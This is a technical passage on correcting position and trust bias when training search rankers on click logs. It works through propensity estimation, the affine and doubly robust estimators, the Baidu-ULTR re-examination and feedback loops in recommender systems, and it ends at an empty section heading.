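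### Estimating the propensities

The formula's accuracy depends on its propensities, which have to be estimated because a log does not record which results users looked at. Chapelle and Zhang explain that the average click rate at each position is a biased estimate. Better items tend to be ranked higher, so the click rate reflects their quality as well as their position. If the order is always A, B, C, the click rates at the first two positions are 0.40 and 0.15. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.375, well below the true $p_2/p_1$ of 0.5, so a ranker corrected with it would give too much weight to clicks on the second result.

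**Random swaps.** A company can avoid this problem by swapping the first result with the one in place $k$ in a random sample of searches. Chance alone then decides whether the usual first result stays on top, so its average relevance is the same in both groups. Call its click rate $\hat c_1$ when it stays and $\hat c_k$ when it moves to place $k$. Under the position-based model, relevance cancels from their ratio:

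$$\frac{\hat c_k}{\hat c_1}\approx\frac{p_k\,\bar r}{p_1\,\bar r}=\frac{p_k}{p_1}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average relevance. Ratios are enough for training, because multiplying every propensity by the same number does not change which ranker scores best.

Swapping results gives users in the sample a worse ranking, and some of them find their best result far down the page. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) adds that swaps use the data rather inefficiently. The experiment can be small, though, and once it ends, the company can return to a fixed ranking and keep using the estimates until its pages or its users change.

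**Intervention harvesting.** Agarwal and colleagues realised that companies already run something like swap experiments whenever they compare rankers, so a company can estimate position bias without showing users any extra rankings. Suppose an A/B test sends 9,000 kettle searches to an old ranker that puts page A second, and 1,000 to a new one that puts it first. Page A gets 1,800 clicks from the old ranker's users and 400 from the new one's. The click rates are 0.2 and 0.4, so $p_2/p_1$ is 0.5.

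To apply this to a whole log, the method follows these steps for each pair of places $k$ and $k'$:

1. Find every combination of a query and an item that one ranker puts in place $k$ and another puts in place $k'$.
2. Divide each click on such an item in place $k$ by the number of searches handled by rankers that put it there, and add up the results.
3. Do the same for place $k'$.
4. Take the ratio of the two sums as an estimate of $p_k/p_{k'}$.

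The same query doesn't have to occur more than once, because the company can work out where each ranker would have put an item even if only one ranker served the search. The full estimator combines all pairs of positions, so it can compare the first position with the tenth even if no item ever moved that far. Agarwal and colleagues found that this estimator gave better estimates than existing methods on two real systems, arXiv's full-text search and Google Drive search.

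The key assumption is that each ranker received the same mix of queries and users. A properly randomised A/B test guarantees this, but logs from rankers used one after another do not, because people who searched in December may have wanted different things from those who searched in June. The rankers must also place some items in different positions, although small differences are enough.

Because harvesting puts no extra burden on users, a company can estimate a separate set of propensities for each kind of search. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends the method to propensities that vary continuously with the context of the query. This might help with searches for a particular website, where clicks fall off especially fast below the first result. Chapelle and Zhang, however, argue that the quality of the first result causes this drop,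 rather than the kind of query. The first result for such a query is usually excellent, so few people need to read further. If they are right, propensities estimated by query type will be too low on pages where the first result is bad.

**Expectation-maximisation.** Another approach is to estimate propensities and relevance together from an ordinary log. It starts with rough guesses for both and repeats two steps. The first uses the current guesses to work out how likely it is that a user examined each item they did not click. Suppose page A stands second, with $p_2=0.5$ and $r_A=0.4$. A user who does not click it examined it with probability

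$$\frac{p_2(1-r_A)}{1-p_2 r_A}=\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.8}=0.375$$

Similarly, the probability that the user would have clicked page A if they had looked, but did not look, is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.25. The second step treats these probabilities as data. The new $p_k$ is the average probability that users examined place $k$, where a click counts as 1, and the new $r_d$ is calculated from the corresponding probabilities for relevance.

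*ULTRA* (Tran, Yang and Ai, 2021), a toolbox of algorithms that correct for position bias, describes regression-based EM, in which a ranker predicts relevance from an item's features, so the same query doesn't have to recur. It also describes the dual learning algorithm, which trains a ranker on clicks divided by estimated propensity and a propensity model on clicks divided by estimated relevance.

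These methods don't change what users see, but they rely on an assumption about relevance instead of an experiment. Agarwal and colleagues object that building an accurate relevance model is as hard as the ranking problem, and that a wrong model can bias the propensities. For example, if the model doesn't capture why users like the pages at the top, it may attribute their clicks to position.

**Two-tower models.** A model with two towers, popular in industry, has one part that scores the item from its features and another that scores its position. In the additive version, the model adds the two scores and turns the sum into a click probability:

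$$P(\text{click}\mid d,k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f(x_d)+g(k))}}$$

where $x_d$ stands for the features of item $d$. Engineers train both parts on ordinary clicks, then discard the position score $g$ and rank new items by $f$ alone. Chapelle and Zhang described the same formula without neural networks, and noted that it is easier to fit than a product of probabilities.

Adding scores and multiplying probabilities imply different position effects. Suppose half of users examine the second place. Moving an item from first to second then cuts its clicks per search from 0.9 to 0.45 if its $r$ is 0.9, and from 0.1 to 0.05 if its $r$ is 0.1. To reproduce these drops, the position score would have to fall by 2.40 for the first item and 0.75 for the second, but the model has only one position score for each place. The model also has no built-in way to separate the effect of position from that of item quality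 when the old ranker consistently put good items on top, which causes trouble on real logs.

Any method that learns from clicks alone needs data in which items appear in more than one position. If page A is always second and gets 0.2 clicks per search, $p_2=0.5$ and $r_A=0.4$ fit the data exactly as well as $p_2=0.25$ and $r_A=0.8$. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis point out that, in general, many combinations of values can explain the same clicks equally well, but existing methods report only one and don't indicate how uncertain it is. Their own model gives a probability distribution for each value. They concede that training can in theory shrink a distribution to a single point, so the distribution's width is at best a rough guide to the uncertainty.

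On the Baidu data, Hager and colleagues found that regression-based EM and three forms of harvesting gave broadly similar propensities. This agreement is reassuring about the estimates, but it isn't evidence for the position-based model, because all four methods assume it. When users don't behave as the model assumes, the ranker can perform much worse. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020) compared rankers trained by IPS on two sets of simulated clicks, using the same queries and the same number of clicks. With position-based propensities, the ranker did significantly better when trained on clicks from position-based users than on clicks from users who followed a form of the cascade model.

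### Correcting for trust bias

The position-based model cannot represent what Joachims and colleagues saw in the swapped results, where people looked at both results and still favoured the worse one on top. In the position-based model, a useless item that attracts nobody gets no clicks anywhere. The trust-bias model adds a term for clicks that an item gets from its place alone:

$$P(\text{click}\mid d,k)=\alpha_k\,r_d+\beta_k$$

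Here $\beta_k$ is the probability that a user clicks an irrelevant item in position $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is how much full relevance adds to that probability. From here on, $r_d$ stands for relevance apart from the effect of position. If every $\beta_k$ is zero, the model reduces to the position-based model.

Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024), in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, simulated users with the following values, which they based on an earlier empirical study:

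| Place | $\alpha_k$ | $\beta_k$ (clicks if irrelevant) | $\alpha_k+\beta_k$ (clicks if fully relevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

With these values, a click on the first result is weak evidence of relevance. A fully relevant item in first place is only about 1.5 times as likely to get a click as an irrelevant one, compared with 7.5 times in fifth place.

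Take an irrelevant item in first place and an item with relevance 0.5 in third. Their click probabilities are

$$0.35\times0+0.65=0.65\quad\text{and}\quad 0.55\times0.5+0.15=0.425$$

so a ranker that sorts by clicks keeps the irrelevant item on top. An engineer who knows only about position bias might divide by $\alpha_k+\beta_k$, the click probability of a fully relevant item in each place. This gives

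$$\frac{0.65}{1.00}=0.65\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{0.425}{0.70}\approx0.61$$

The gap has almost closed, but the order is still wrong. No other divisor would recover the true values, because the irrelevant item's true relevance is zero and dividing 0.65 by a number never gives zero.

The affine correction first subtracts the clicks due to trust and then divides by the effect of relevance:

$$\hat r=\frac{c-\beta_k}{\alpha_k}$$

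Applied to the average click rates, it gives

$$\frac{0.65-0.65}{0.35}=0\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{0.425-0.15}{0.55}=0.5$$

which are the true values.

Unlike plain IPS, this correction also counts missing clicks. In a single search, a click on the first result contributes (1 − 0.65)/0.35, or 1, while a missing click contributes −0.65/0.35, or about −1.86. If most people click whatever is on top, a user who doesn't click it reveals more than one who does. Some contributions fall far outside the range from 0 to 1, and only their average over many searches is meaningful. The correction would still put the irrelevant item ahead about 16 percent of the time with ten searches for each item, and about 0.1 percent of the time with a hundred.

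The correction also depends on accurate values of $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$, which researchers commonly assume are known, as Gupta and colleagues note. If the engineer used 0.55 for $\beta_1$ when the true value was 0.65, the irrelevant item would get an estimated relevance of 0.29. It would then outrank any item with a true relevance below 0.29, even if the estimates for all other positions were perfect.

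### The doubly robust estimator

Items that users rarely saw have few clicks, but their features may still indicate whether they are relevant. The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction of relevance, $\hat R$, and uses clicks to correct its errors. For one item in one search it is

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DR}}=\hat R+\frac{c-\alpha_k\hat R-\beta_k}{\rho}$$

The numerator is the difference between the observed click (1 or 0) and the click probability implied by the prediction. The denominator $\rho$ is the average of $\alpha_k$ over the positions where the logging policy might have put the item. Both $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are zero when the policy does not show the item. The second term averages zero if the prediction is right, and it corrects a wrong prediction on average as long as $\rho$ is above zero.

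The estimator is called doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the prediction is right or the item had some chance of exposure. Both cases also require the click model and its parameter values to be right, so the method is less robust than its name suggests.

Setting $\hat R$ to zero turns the formula into the affine correction. If an item always appears in the same place, $\rho$ equals $\alpha_k$ and the prediction cancels out, so the two methods give the same estimate. The prediction affects the estimate when the logging policy varies. Suppose the policy shows an item with relevance 0.5 in third place in half of all searches and hides it in the rest, so $\rho$ is 0.275. The variance of the estimate from one search is 1.87 with $\hat R=0$ and 1.62 with a perfect prediction of 0.5, a reduction of 13 percent. The benefit can be much greater when engineers also limit the influence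 of small propensities.

In simulations by Gupta and colleagues, the doubly robust estimator needed far less data than the affine version of IPS to approach the performance of a ranker trained on true relevance. Affine IPS still fell short of that performance after a billion clicks. But with fewer than about 100,000 simulated searches, the doubly robust ranker performed much worse than the ranker it was meant to replace, probably because its relevance predictions were still poor. The simulated users followed the trust-bias model exactly, and its parameters were known, so these results show how much data the methods need when their assumptions hold. Gupta and colleagues also developed training objectives that prevent the early losses by keeping the new ranking close to the old one.

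### Small propensities and items that nobody saw

An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong in any one log. Under the position-based model, the IPS estimate of an item's relevance from one search has variance

$$\frac{r_d}{p_k}-r_d^2$$

For page A, where $r$ is 0.4, this is 0.24 in first place and 1.44 in third. In a place that only one user in a hundred examines, it is 39.84, so the estimate would need 166 times as many searches as in first place to be equally precise. Each click there counts as a hundred clicks, even if the user clicked by accident.

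Training makes this worse, because the optimiser selects rankings with high estimated scores and so tends to pick items whose estimates are high by chance. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, warns that with limited data this variance can lead a company to deploy a ranker worse than its current one. The live test by Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel was relatively safe from this problem because its smallest propensity was about 0.12, so no click had a weight of more than about eight.

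The usual remedy is propensity clipping, which raises every propensity below a threshold to that threshold and so caps the weight of a click. Gupta and colleagues set the threshold at $10/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ searches. With 10,000 searches the threshold is 0.1, so no click can count for more than ten. With a million it is 0.01. With 100 it is 1, so every click counts once and no correction for examination remains.

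Clipping reduces variance but adds bias. If the true propensity is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.1, plain IPS will on average estimate a tenth of the item's relevance. The error always lowers the estimates for items to which the old ranker gave little exposure, so a heavily clipped correction preserves some of the old order. With the doubly robust estimator, clipping mixes the item's true relevance with the model's prediction. In this example, the estimate would on average be 10 percent true relevance and 90 percent prediction, which is an improvement only if the prediction is reasonably good.

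IPS cannot correct for page D, the good page that the old ranker never showed, because its propensity is zero and it has no clicks to weight. The log would look the same whether page D were perfect or worthless. The proof that IPS is unbiased therefore requires every relevant item to have a propensity above zero. Many systems routinely violate this requirement because they show a fixed number of results, and users cannot click anything below the cutoff.

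The doubly robust estimator's value for page D comes entirely from the model's prediction. If the old ranker excluded page D because of a feature that the model also handles incorrectly, the prediction will have the same error, and there will be no clicks on page D to correct it.

A little randomness in the logging policy solves the problem in principle. If the old ranker had put page D in third place in one search out of 20, the page's propensity would have been 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.0125. Each click on it would have counted as 80, so the estimate would have been noisy but right on average. The company has to add the randomness before it collects the log, and candidate retrieval has to find page D.

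## Checking the correction on real search logs

Most of the evidence for these corrections comes from simulated clicks. A researcher takes a public dataset in which experts graded the results for each query, orders the results, and generates clicks with a formula such as the position-based model. In the formula, the chance that a user clicks a result after examining it depends on the expert grade. The researcher then trains a ranker on the corrected clicks and scores it against the same grades.

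This test is biased in the correction's favor. The simulated users follow the model that the correction assumes, so dividing by the propensity removes the position effect exactly. Pages that experts graded 0 get few clicks, so nothing in the data resembles page C, the clickbait. The old ranker is also easy to beat. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) notes that simulations commonly use a weak ranker trained on 1 percent of the data, whereas a real search engine starts from a strong one. Simulations can confirm that a method works when its assumptions hold, but testing those assumptions requires real clicks.

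### The Baidu log

Baidu-ULTR, the dataset described earlier, let researchers outside the search companies run such a test. (ULTR stands for unbiased learning to rank, the usual name for training rankers on corrected clicks.) Zou, Mao and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, where they warned that good results on older datasets might not hold in practice. Most of those datasets used synthetic clicks, and they lacked the original text and full details of how each result looked on the page.

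The new data came from a random sample of Baidu's traffic in April 2022. Besides the 1.2 billion sessions, the dataset has 7,008 queries whose results experts graded from 0 to 4. Zou and colleagues trained BERT, a type of language model, to rank results using their text. They compared naive training, which treats clicks as unbiased signs of relevance, with four corrections: IPS, regression-based EM, the dual learning algorithm, and pairwise debiasing, which learns separate propensities for clicks and missing clicks. According to Hager and colleagues, who re-examined the experiment in 2024, the corrections were not significantly better than naive training overall, although the dual learning algorithm did better on frequent queries.

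### The 2024 re-examination

Hager and colleagues first scored a random ordering of the graded results. Its DCG over the first ten places (DCG@10) was about 6.69, higher than any ranker's in the original experiment. If every ranker does worse than chance, small differences between them are poor evidence for or against a correction.

They found other faults too. The IPS runs had used fixed propensities that came with the ULTRA toolbox instead of estimates from Baidu's own log. About a fifth of the documents were placeholders, either a box titled "what other people searched" or an entry with only a dash for a title. Most methods used a pointwise loss, which trains the model to predict the click on each result separately. A listwise loss compares all the results on a page, and LambdaRank compares pairs of results, giving more weight to the pairs that most affect the ranking score.

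For their own experiment, Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders and trained on about 1.8 million sessions. They estimated propensities from the log by intervention harvesting and clipped them at 0.1. They compared six corrections with naive training under the same loss, using three sets of input features. One came from Baidu's released BERT model, another from a BERT model that they had trained from scratch, and the third consisted of traditional measures of how well a document's words match the query. They tuned each method and averaged five runs. These are the DCG@10 scores on 6,985 graded queries:

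| Loss and method | Baidu's BERT | Retrained BERT | Word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, naive | 6.111 | 7.546 | 6.757 |
| Pointwise, two-tower | 6.114 | 7.639 | 6.698 |
| Pointwise, regression-based EM | 6.257 | 7.657 | 6.729 |
| Pointwise, IPS | 5.915 | 7.436 | 6.717 |
| Listwise, naive | 6.388 | 7.844 | 7.443 |
| Listwise, IPS | 6.359 | 7.885 | 7.522 |
| Listwise, dual learning algorithm | 6.378 | 7.890 | 7.512 |
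| LambdaRank, naive | 6.570 | 8.233 | 7.810 |
| LambdaRank, pairwise debiasing | 6.550 | 8.216 | 7.761 |

No correction raised a score by more than 0.15, and several lowered it. Replacing Baidu's BERT features with the retrained ones raised the naive pointwise score by 1.4. With the retrained features, switching from the pointwise loss to LambdaRank added 0.69 without any correction. Every ranker that used Baidu's BERT features did worse than the random ordering, so the features were the main cause of the original experiment's low scores.

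The corrections did improve click prediction, so a team that judged pointwise IPS and the two-tower model by that measure would have adopted both. Hager and colleagues measured click prediction by negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is larger when the model gave a lower probability to what the user did. With the retrained BERT features, pointwise IPS reduced the penalty from 0.221 to 0.214 but also reduced DCG@10 from 7.546 to 7.436. The two-tower model had the lowest penalty, 0.213, and a slightly higher DCG@10 than naive training, but its DCG@1, which scores only the top result, fell from 1.705 to 1.656.

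BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by the query words they contain, reached 9.544 without tuning. It beat every click-trained model in the study, including those that had the BM25 score as an input. Training on clicks led those models to rank documents worse than they would have by using the BM25 score alone.

Hager and colleagues also applied the corrections while training the language model itself. The effects were much larger but inconsistent. With the pointwise loss, the two-tower model raised DCG@10 from 7.251 to 7.456, while IPS lowered it to 6.296. With the listwise loss, naive training scored 8.478, ahead of the dual learning algorithm at 7.802 and IPS at 7.450. They trained only one model for each method, which took about 46 hours on four GPUs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

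### Why the corrections may have failed

A lack of position bias is an unlikely explanation, because four methods of estimating it on this log gave similar results, all showing a strong effect. However, the log may contain other biases that correcting for position does not remove. In *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Mao, Zou and colleagues (2024), some of whom had worked on the dataset, tested a correction that also covers a result's height on the screen and its media type, such as video. Their method uses statistical tests to work out which of these properties affect clicks and which depend on relevance. It then reweights the data to break the link between relevance and presentation, and trains the ranker only on the part of the click that it attributes to relevance.

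Their method raised DCG@10 from 6.170 with naive training to 6.410, while the best correction for position alone reached 6.236. This supports the idea that presentation matters. But they used Baidu's released BERT model, and 6.410 is below the score Hager and colleagues calculated for random ranking on a nearly identical test set. It is unclear whether the gain would hold with better features.

Mao and colleagues also suggest that Baidu may already correct for position, leaving little to gain from correcting again. But users of a corrected ranker would still look at the top result first, so their clicks would still be biased. A more plausible argument is that Baidu's ranking was already good, which left any new ranker less room to improve.

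A good ranking causes another problem, because many of the results that users don't click are relevant, but training usually treats them as irrelevant. An average session in the cleaned sample has about eight results and 0.69 clicks. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *CIR at the NTCIR-17 ULTRE-2 Task*, considered this mislabelling a much more serious problem on Baidu's log than position bias. They trained a model with the dual learning algorithm, used its predictions to relabel the unclicked results, and trained a second model on the new labels. NDCG@10 rose from 0.5247 to 0.5355, about the same as the 0.5350 of a decision-tree model trained directly on expert grades. They did not train an uncorrected model for comparison, so the experiment supports relabelling but doesn't show whether the position correction helped.

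The graded queries may also be a poor test of what the rankers learned. Only 12.7 percent of them occur in the training sample. The training data contain the top ten results for each query, while the experts also graded documents drawn from the top 1,000 candidates, many presumably much less relevant. Nearly all of the top ten results probably contain the query's words, so they give a model little evidence that a page without those words is usually irrelevant, which could explain BM25's success. If this is the reason, the test mostly measures how well a ranker rejects bad candidates, and a correction that improved the order of the top ten might hardly change the score.

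The experts and the users may have disagreed. An expert grades a document for a query without knowing what the user searched for a minute earlier, and the user may have wanted something more specific. In that case, more accurate click prediction would give users results that they prefer but experts don't. Clickbait would produce the same pattern in the data, so the Baidu results don't show whether a ranker is serving users better than experts realise or hacking its reward.

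### When a two-tower model can separate position from relevance

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, who also worked on the re-examination, later studied a more specific failure found in earlier experiments, in which two-tower models ranked worse when their training clicks came from a better ranker. This is a problem for companies, which expect their rankers to keep improving.

One possible cause is that the log cannot identify the model's parameters, meaning that more than one set of values fits the clicks equally well. The two-tower model predicts clicks from the sum of a relevance score $f_d$ for item $d$ and a position score $g(k)$ for place $k$. If each item always appears in the same place, one can choose any number $\Delta_k$ for each place and set

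$$g'(k)=g(k)+\Delta_k,\qquad f'_d=f_d-\Delta_k$$

The sums stay the same, and so do the predicted clicks.

Suppose the old ranker always puts page B first and page A second. Let the true position scores be 0 and −1, and the true relevance scores 0 for B and 0.5 for A. The sums are 0 and −0.5, which give click probabilities of 0.50 and 0.38. A model with position scores of 0 and 0, and relevance scores of 0 for B and −0.5 for A, predicts the same click probabilities but wrongly ranks B above A. More data from the same ranker would not help distinguish the two models.

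If page A sometimes appears first, the same relevance score has to fit its clicks in both places, which forces $\Delta_1=\Delta_2$. Not every item needs to appear in more than one place. Two places are linked if some item has appeared in both. If these links connect all the places, directly or through other places, the only remaining freedom is to add the same number to every position score and subtract it from every relevance score, which doesn't change the ranking. If items only swap within the top three places or within the rest, the model cannot compare items across the two groups.

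Most real models calculate relevance from an item's features, so a similar item in another place can substitute for the same item. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke prove that if items with features $x_1$ and $x_2$ appear in places $k$ and $k'$, then

$$|\Delta_k-\Delta_{k'}|\le 2L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

Here $L$ is a limit on how quickly the relevance score can change as the features change. With $L=1$ and items 0.1 apart, the two offsets can differ by at most 0.2. Adding features makes close matches between positions rarer, and a deep neural network may have a large $L$, so a more powerful model may be harder to identify. Correcting for more than position also makes identification harder. Five positions, three content types and two device types form 30 combinations, and the data must connect all of them.

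### How a strong logging policy distorts the estimates

Identifiability alone doesn't explain why two-tower models got gradually worse as the logging policy improved, since the places are either connected or not. The rest of the explanation lies in the model's errors. Let $\pi(d,k\mid q)$ be the probability that the logging policy shows item $d$ in place $k$ for query $q$, and let $\epsilon(q,d,k)$ be the true click probability minus the predicted one. For a model with a separate relevance score for each item and query, training stops when the weighted errors balance for each item and for each place:

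$$\sum_k \pi(d,k\mid q)\,\epsilon(q,d,k)=0,\qquad \sum_q\sum_d \pi(d,k\mid q)\,\epsilon(q,d,k)=0$$

The second sum assumes that all queries are equally common. If the model can match users' true behaviour, every error can be zero and the logging policy makes no difference. Otherwise, the estimates depend on the policy, because it determines which errors count most.

Suppose the old ranker promoted recent news stories but the new model has no information about their age. Recent stories get more clicks than the new model predicts, mostly when they are shown in first place. The model attributes the extra clicks to the position, so it overestimates the advantage of being first and undervalues the stories shown there. The better the old ranker was at using information that the new one lacks, the larger this error can be.

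Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke checked this in simulations based on 31,531 queries from Bing, with a million simulated sessions for training. When the model could represent the simulated users, it recovered the true position scores even from the strongest logging policy, as long as the parameters were identifiable. When they created mismatches, for example by giving the logging policy 136 features and the new model only 100, the position scores were wrong, and the error grew as the policy became less random. The error was just as large when the policy deliberately put the worst results on top, so it depends on how consistently the old ranker placed items, not on how good the ranker was.

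Part of the original finding came from how researchers had built their simulations. To imitate a strong ranker, they had sorted results by the expert grades, which the available features cannot fully predict, so the old ranker had information that the new model could never have. When Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke instead used a ranker trained on the features, the harm from a strong logging policy shrank greatly. Simulations can therefore make a correction look worse than it is, as well as better.

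They also tested a remedy that weights each training example by $1/\pi(d,k\mid q)$, so that the model learns as if every item had appeared equally often in every place. This removed the error added by the logging policy but not the error from the mismatch. It had no effect when the policy was fully deterministic, because there were no examples of items in other places to weight. All the simulated users followed the two-tower model's click formula, so these experiments show how the failure can happen but not how common it is. Items in the Baidu log do appear in several places, but Hager and colleagues suspect that Baidu's ranker moved them in response to context missing from the dataset. Such movement may connect the places and still bias the estimates.

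### Good click predictions from wrong attention estimates

The Baidu log doesn't record what users looked at, so nobody can directly check the propensities estimated from it. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (de Leon-Martinez, Moro and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check on a page modelled on Netflix, with ten rows of films that users could swipe sideways. An eye tracker recorded where 87 people looked as they each chose films from 30 such pages. The researchers fitted position-based models to the resulting 2,387 clicks and compared the estimated probabilities of examination with the eye-tracking data.

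Each model's score was its log-likelihood, where values closer to zero are better. Four fits of the same model from different starting guesses all scored −0.2304 on clicks. But when the score also included predictions of what people looked at, the four ranged from −0.7438 to −0.9035. Another model, with one probability for each row and one for each column, had the same click score but scored −1.0146 on the combined measure, worse than the −0.9686 of a crude baseline that assumed people looked at 2 percent of the films.

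Different combinations of examination and appeal can explain the same clicks, and most films in the study had only one click, so the data gave little basis for choosing between those combinations. Starting from eye-tracking data made the estimates more realistic and had little effect on click prediction. The best models trained on both clicks and eye movements did better on both measures than any model trained on clicks alone. The differences in click scores are small, and only about a tenth of the clicks were in the test set, so the advantage in click prediction may not hold elsewhere. The differences on the combined measure are much larger. A team could therefore choose the model with the best click predictions and still give its clicks the wrong IPS weights.

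### Results that favour correction

The ranker trained with IPS won the live test by Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, which remains important evidence that correction can help real users. On Baidu's log, the clearest gains are on common queries. For the more frequent half of the query groups, Mao and colleagues report a DCG@10 of 8.873 with naive training, 9.017 with the dual learning algorithm and 9.247 with their own method. For the rarer half, their method was slightly ahead over the first ten results but behind naive training over the first five. Estimating several biases at once probably takes more data than rare queries provide.

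The competitions on Baidu's data are harder to interpret. The team that won the 2023 contest for rankers trained on clicks used a two-tower model and reported gains from correcting for height and media type, but the contestants did not compare their systems with uncorrected ones. Niu, Mao and colleagues, in *Overview of the NTCIR-17 Unbiased Learning to Rank Evaluation 2 (ULTRE-2) Task*, describe a later evaluation that included that comparison. According to Hager and colleagues, the dual learning algorithm beat uncorrected models trained with a pointwise loss but was only marginally better than those trained with a listwise loss. The algorithm also uses a listwise loss, so much of its apparent advantage over the pointwise models may have come from the loss.

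In *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026) reported better rankings on standard benchmarks with a method that corrects for several biases and measures how much bias remains in the relevance estimates. Rankings improved most where position bias and trust bias interacted strongly. This fits the view that correcting for position alone is often not enough, though benchmark gains are weaker evidence than gains with live users.

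### A checklist for a team's own logs

A team can look for most of these problems before it releases a corrected ranker:

1. Look at the most common titles and texts in the log and remove placeholders. Leave the remaining results in their original places, because moving them up would give them the wrong propensities.
2. Score a random ordering, BM25 and the current ranker on the graded queries. If the new ranker loses to the random ordering, fix its features or the test set before comparing corrections.
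3. Estimate propensities from the team's own log with at least two methods, such as intervention harvesting and regression-based EM. If both assume the position-based model, even a small eye-tracking study adds an independent check.
4. Count how many items connect each pair of places, separately for phones and computers if the correction treats them differently. Find out why the items moved. If few items connect two groups of places, or if they moved for reasons that the new model can't represent, add some random swaps.
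5. Compare the corrected ranker with an uncorrected one that has the same loss, features and amount of tuning, and repeat the training several times. On Baidu's log, changing the loss had a much larger effect than any correction.
6. Subtract predicted from actual clicks and check whether the errors vary with the old ranker's score or with where it placed the item. If they do, first look for information that the old ranker used and the new model lacks, then consider weighting examples by how often the old ranker put each item in each place.
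7. Avoid choosing settings by how well they predict raw clicks, since a model can do well at this by reproducing position bias. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) proposes removing the estimated position effect from the validation clicks first, which works only as well as the position effect is estimated.
8. Have experts grade some queries from the training log, including the results that users actually saw. If the corrected ranker predicts clicks better but scores worse on these grades, ask users about the results on which the two disagree.

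## Retraining on clicks the ranker produced

A ranker can still go wrong after a team has fixed everything on that checklist and its clicks reflect relevance, undistorted by position. People can click only on what earlier versions of the ranker showed them.

### How a better page gets shut out

Take two guides to descaling a kettle that compete for a single place on a page. Users click the better guide on 11 percent of displays and the weaker one on 10 percent. The ranker has to find this out from its log:

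1. It shows each guide ten times.
2. It calculates each guide's click rate from all the displays so far.
3. It shows only the guide with the higher rate.
4. It adds the new clicks to the log and goes back to step 2.

Ten displays produce about one click per guide, so luck has a large influence on which guide is ahead. The chance that the better guide gets no clicks and the weaker one gets at least one is

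$$0.89^{10}\times(1-0.9^{10})\approx0.312\times0.651\approx0.20$$

When this happens, the ranker never shows the better guide again, because that guide's observed click rate is zero and the weaker guide's rate can fall but never reach zero. A million more displays would give a very precise estimate of the weaker guide's click rate but no information about the better guide's. Every entry in the log is accurate, so an audit would find no errors.

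The full risk is higher than 20 percent. If neither guide gets a click in its ten displays and the ranker breaks ties at random, whichever guide gets the next click stays ahead for good, which adds about five percentage points. The better guide can also lose after an early click. Suppose it gets one click and the weaker guide gets two. The weaker guide's rate will drift towards 10 percent and at some point dip below it, so the ranker will show the better guide again. If that display gets no click, the better guide's rate drops to 1 in 11, or 9.1 percent, and the weaker guide's rate may never fall that low.

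The mistake loses only one click per hundred displays here because the guides are so similar. A larger difference between the guides would offer only a little protection with so little data. If users clicked the better guide 20 percent of the time, the same accident would still happen in 7 percent of cases.

Choosing at random on a small share of displays keeps the error from becoming permanent. Suppose the ranker picks between the guides by coin toss on 5 percent of displays. Over the next 100,000 displays, a better guide that had been shut out gets about 2,500 displays and 275 clicks, and its observed click rate overtakes the weaker guide's more than nine times in ten. Once the better guide is back on top, the coin tosses lose about 25 clicks per 100,000 displays, compared with 1,000 lost while it was shut out.

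Exploration needs this little traffic and does users this little harm only because there are two guides and both are decent. If the ranker spread the same 5 percent of displays over a thousand candidates, each would get 50 displays in a million, and most of those would show users something worse than the usual result.

### Homogenisation under repeated training

With many users and items, a feedback loop can also make people's choices more alike than their tastes are. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items arrived and each user chose one item they had not chosen before. Users chose the tenth-ranked item only if it appealed to them more than six times as much as the first-ranked item.

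The simulation compared four ordinary recommenders with one that ordered items at random and an ideal one that knew every user's tastes. The ordinary ones recommended what was popular, what matched a user's profile, what the user's friends chose, or what matrix factorisation predicted. Matrix factorisation infers each user's tastes and each item's attributes from the record of who chose what. In one version the recommenders trained once, after 50 steps, and in another they retrained at every step after the tenth.

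Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and calculated the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had chosen divided by the number that at least one had chosen. Two users with ten items each, five of them shared, have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. Users with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so they counted only the overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced. When the recommenders were trained only once, this excess was small and soon disappeared. With repeated training, overlap rose above the ideal level for every recommender except the random one, and it kept rising with more cycles while utility did not.

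The users who lost the most relative to the ideal recommender were generally those whose choices had converged most with their neighbour's. Convergence may not have caused these losses, because a model with an inaccurate estimate of someone's tastes will probably both recommend the wrong things and pair that person with the wrong neighbour.

In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) trained the same matrix factorisation model on its own recommendations and on items drawn at random, and treated the difference as the effect of feedback. In a simulation built from MovieLens film ratings, the model trained on its own recommendations gave users more similar recommendations than the one trained on random items. In their version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, it gave users less similar recommendations. Part of Chaney and colleagues'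 original result may therefore come from how matrix factorisation simplifies people's tastes, or from how much data the model had, rather than from the feedback loop.

### Weighting by the chance of recommendation

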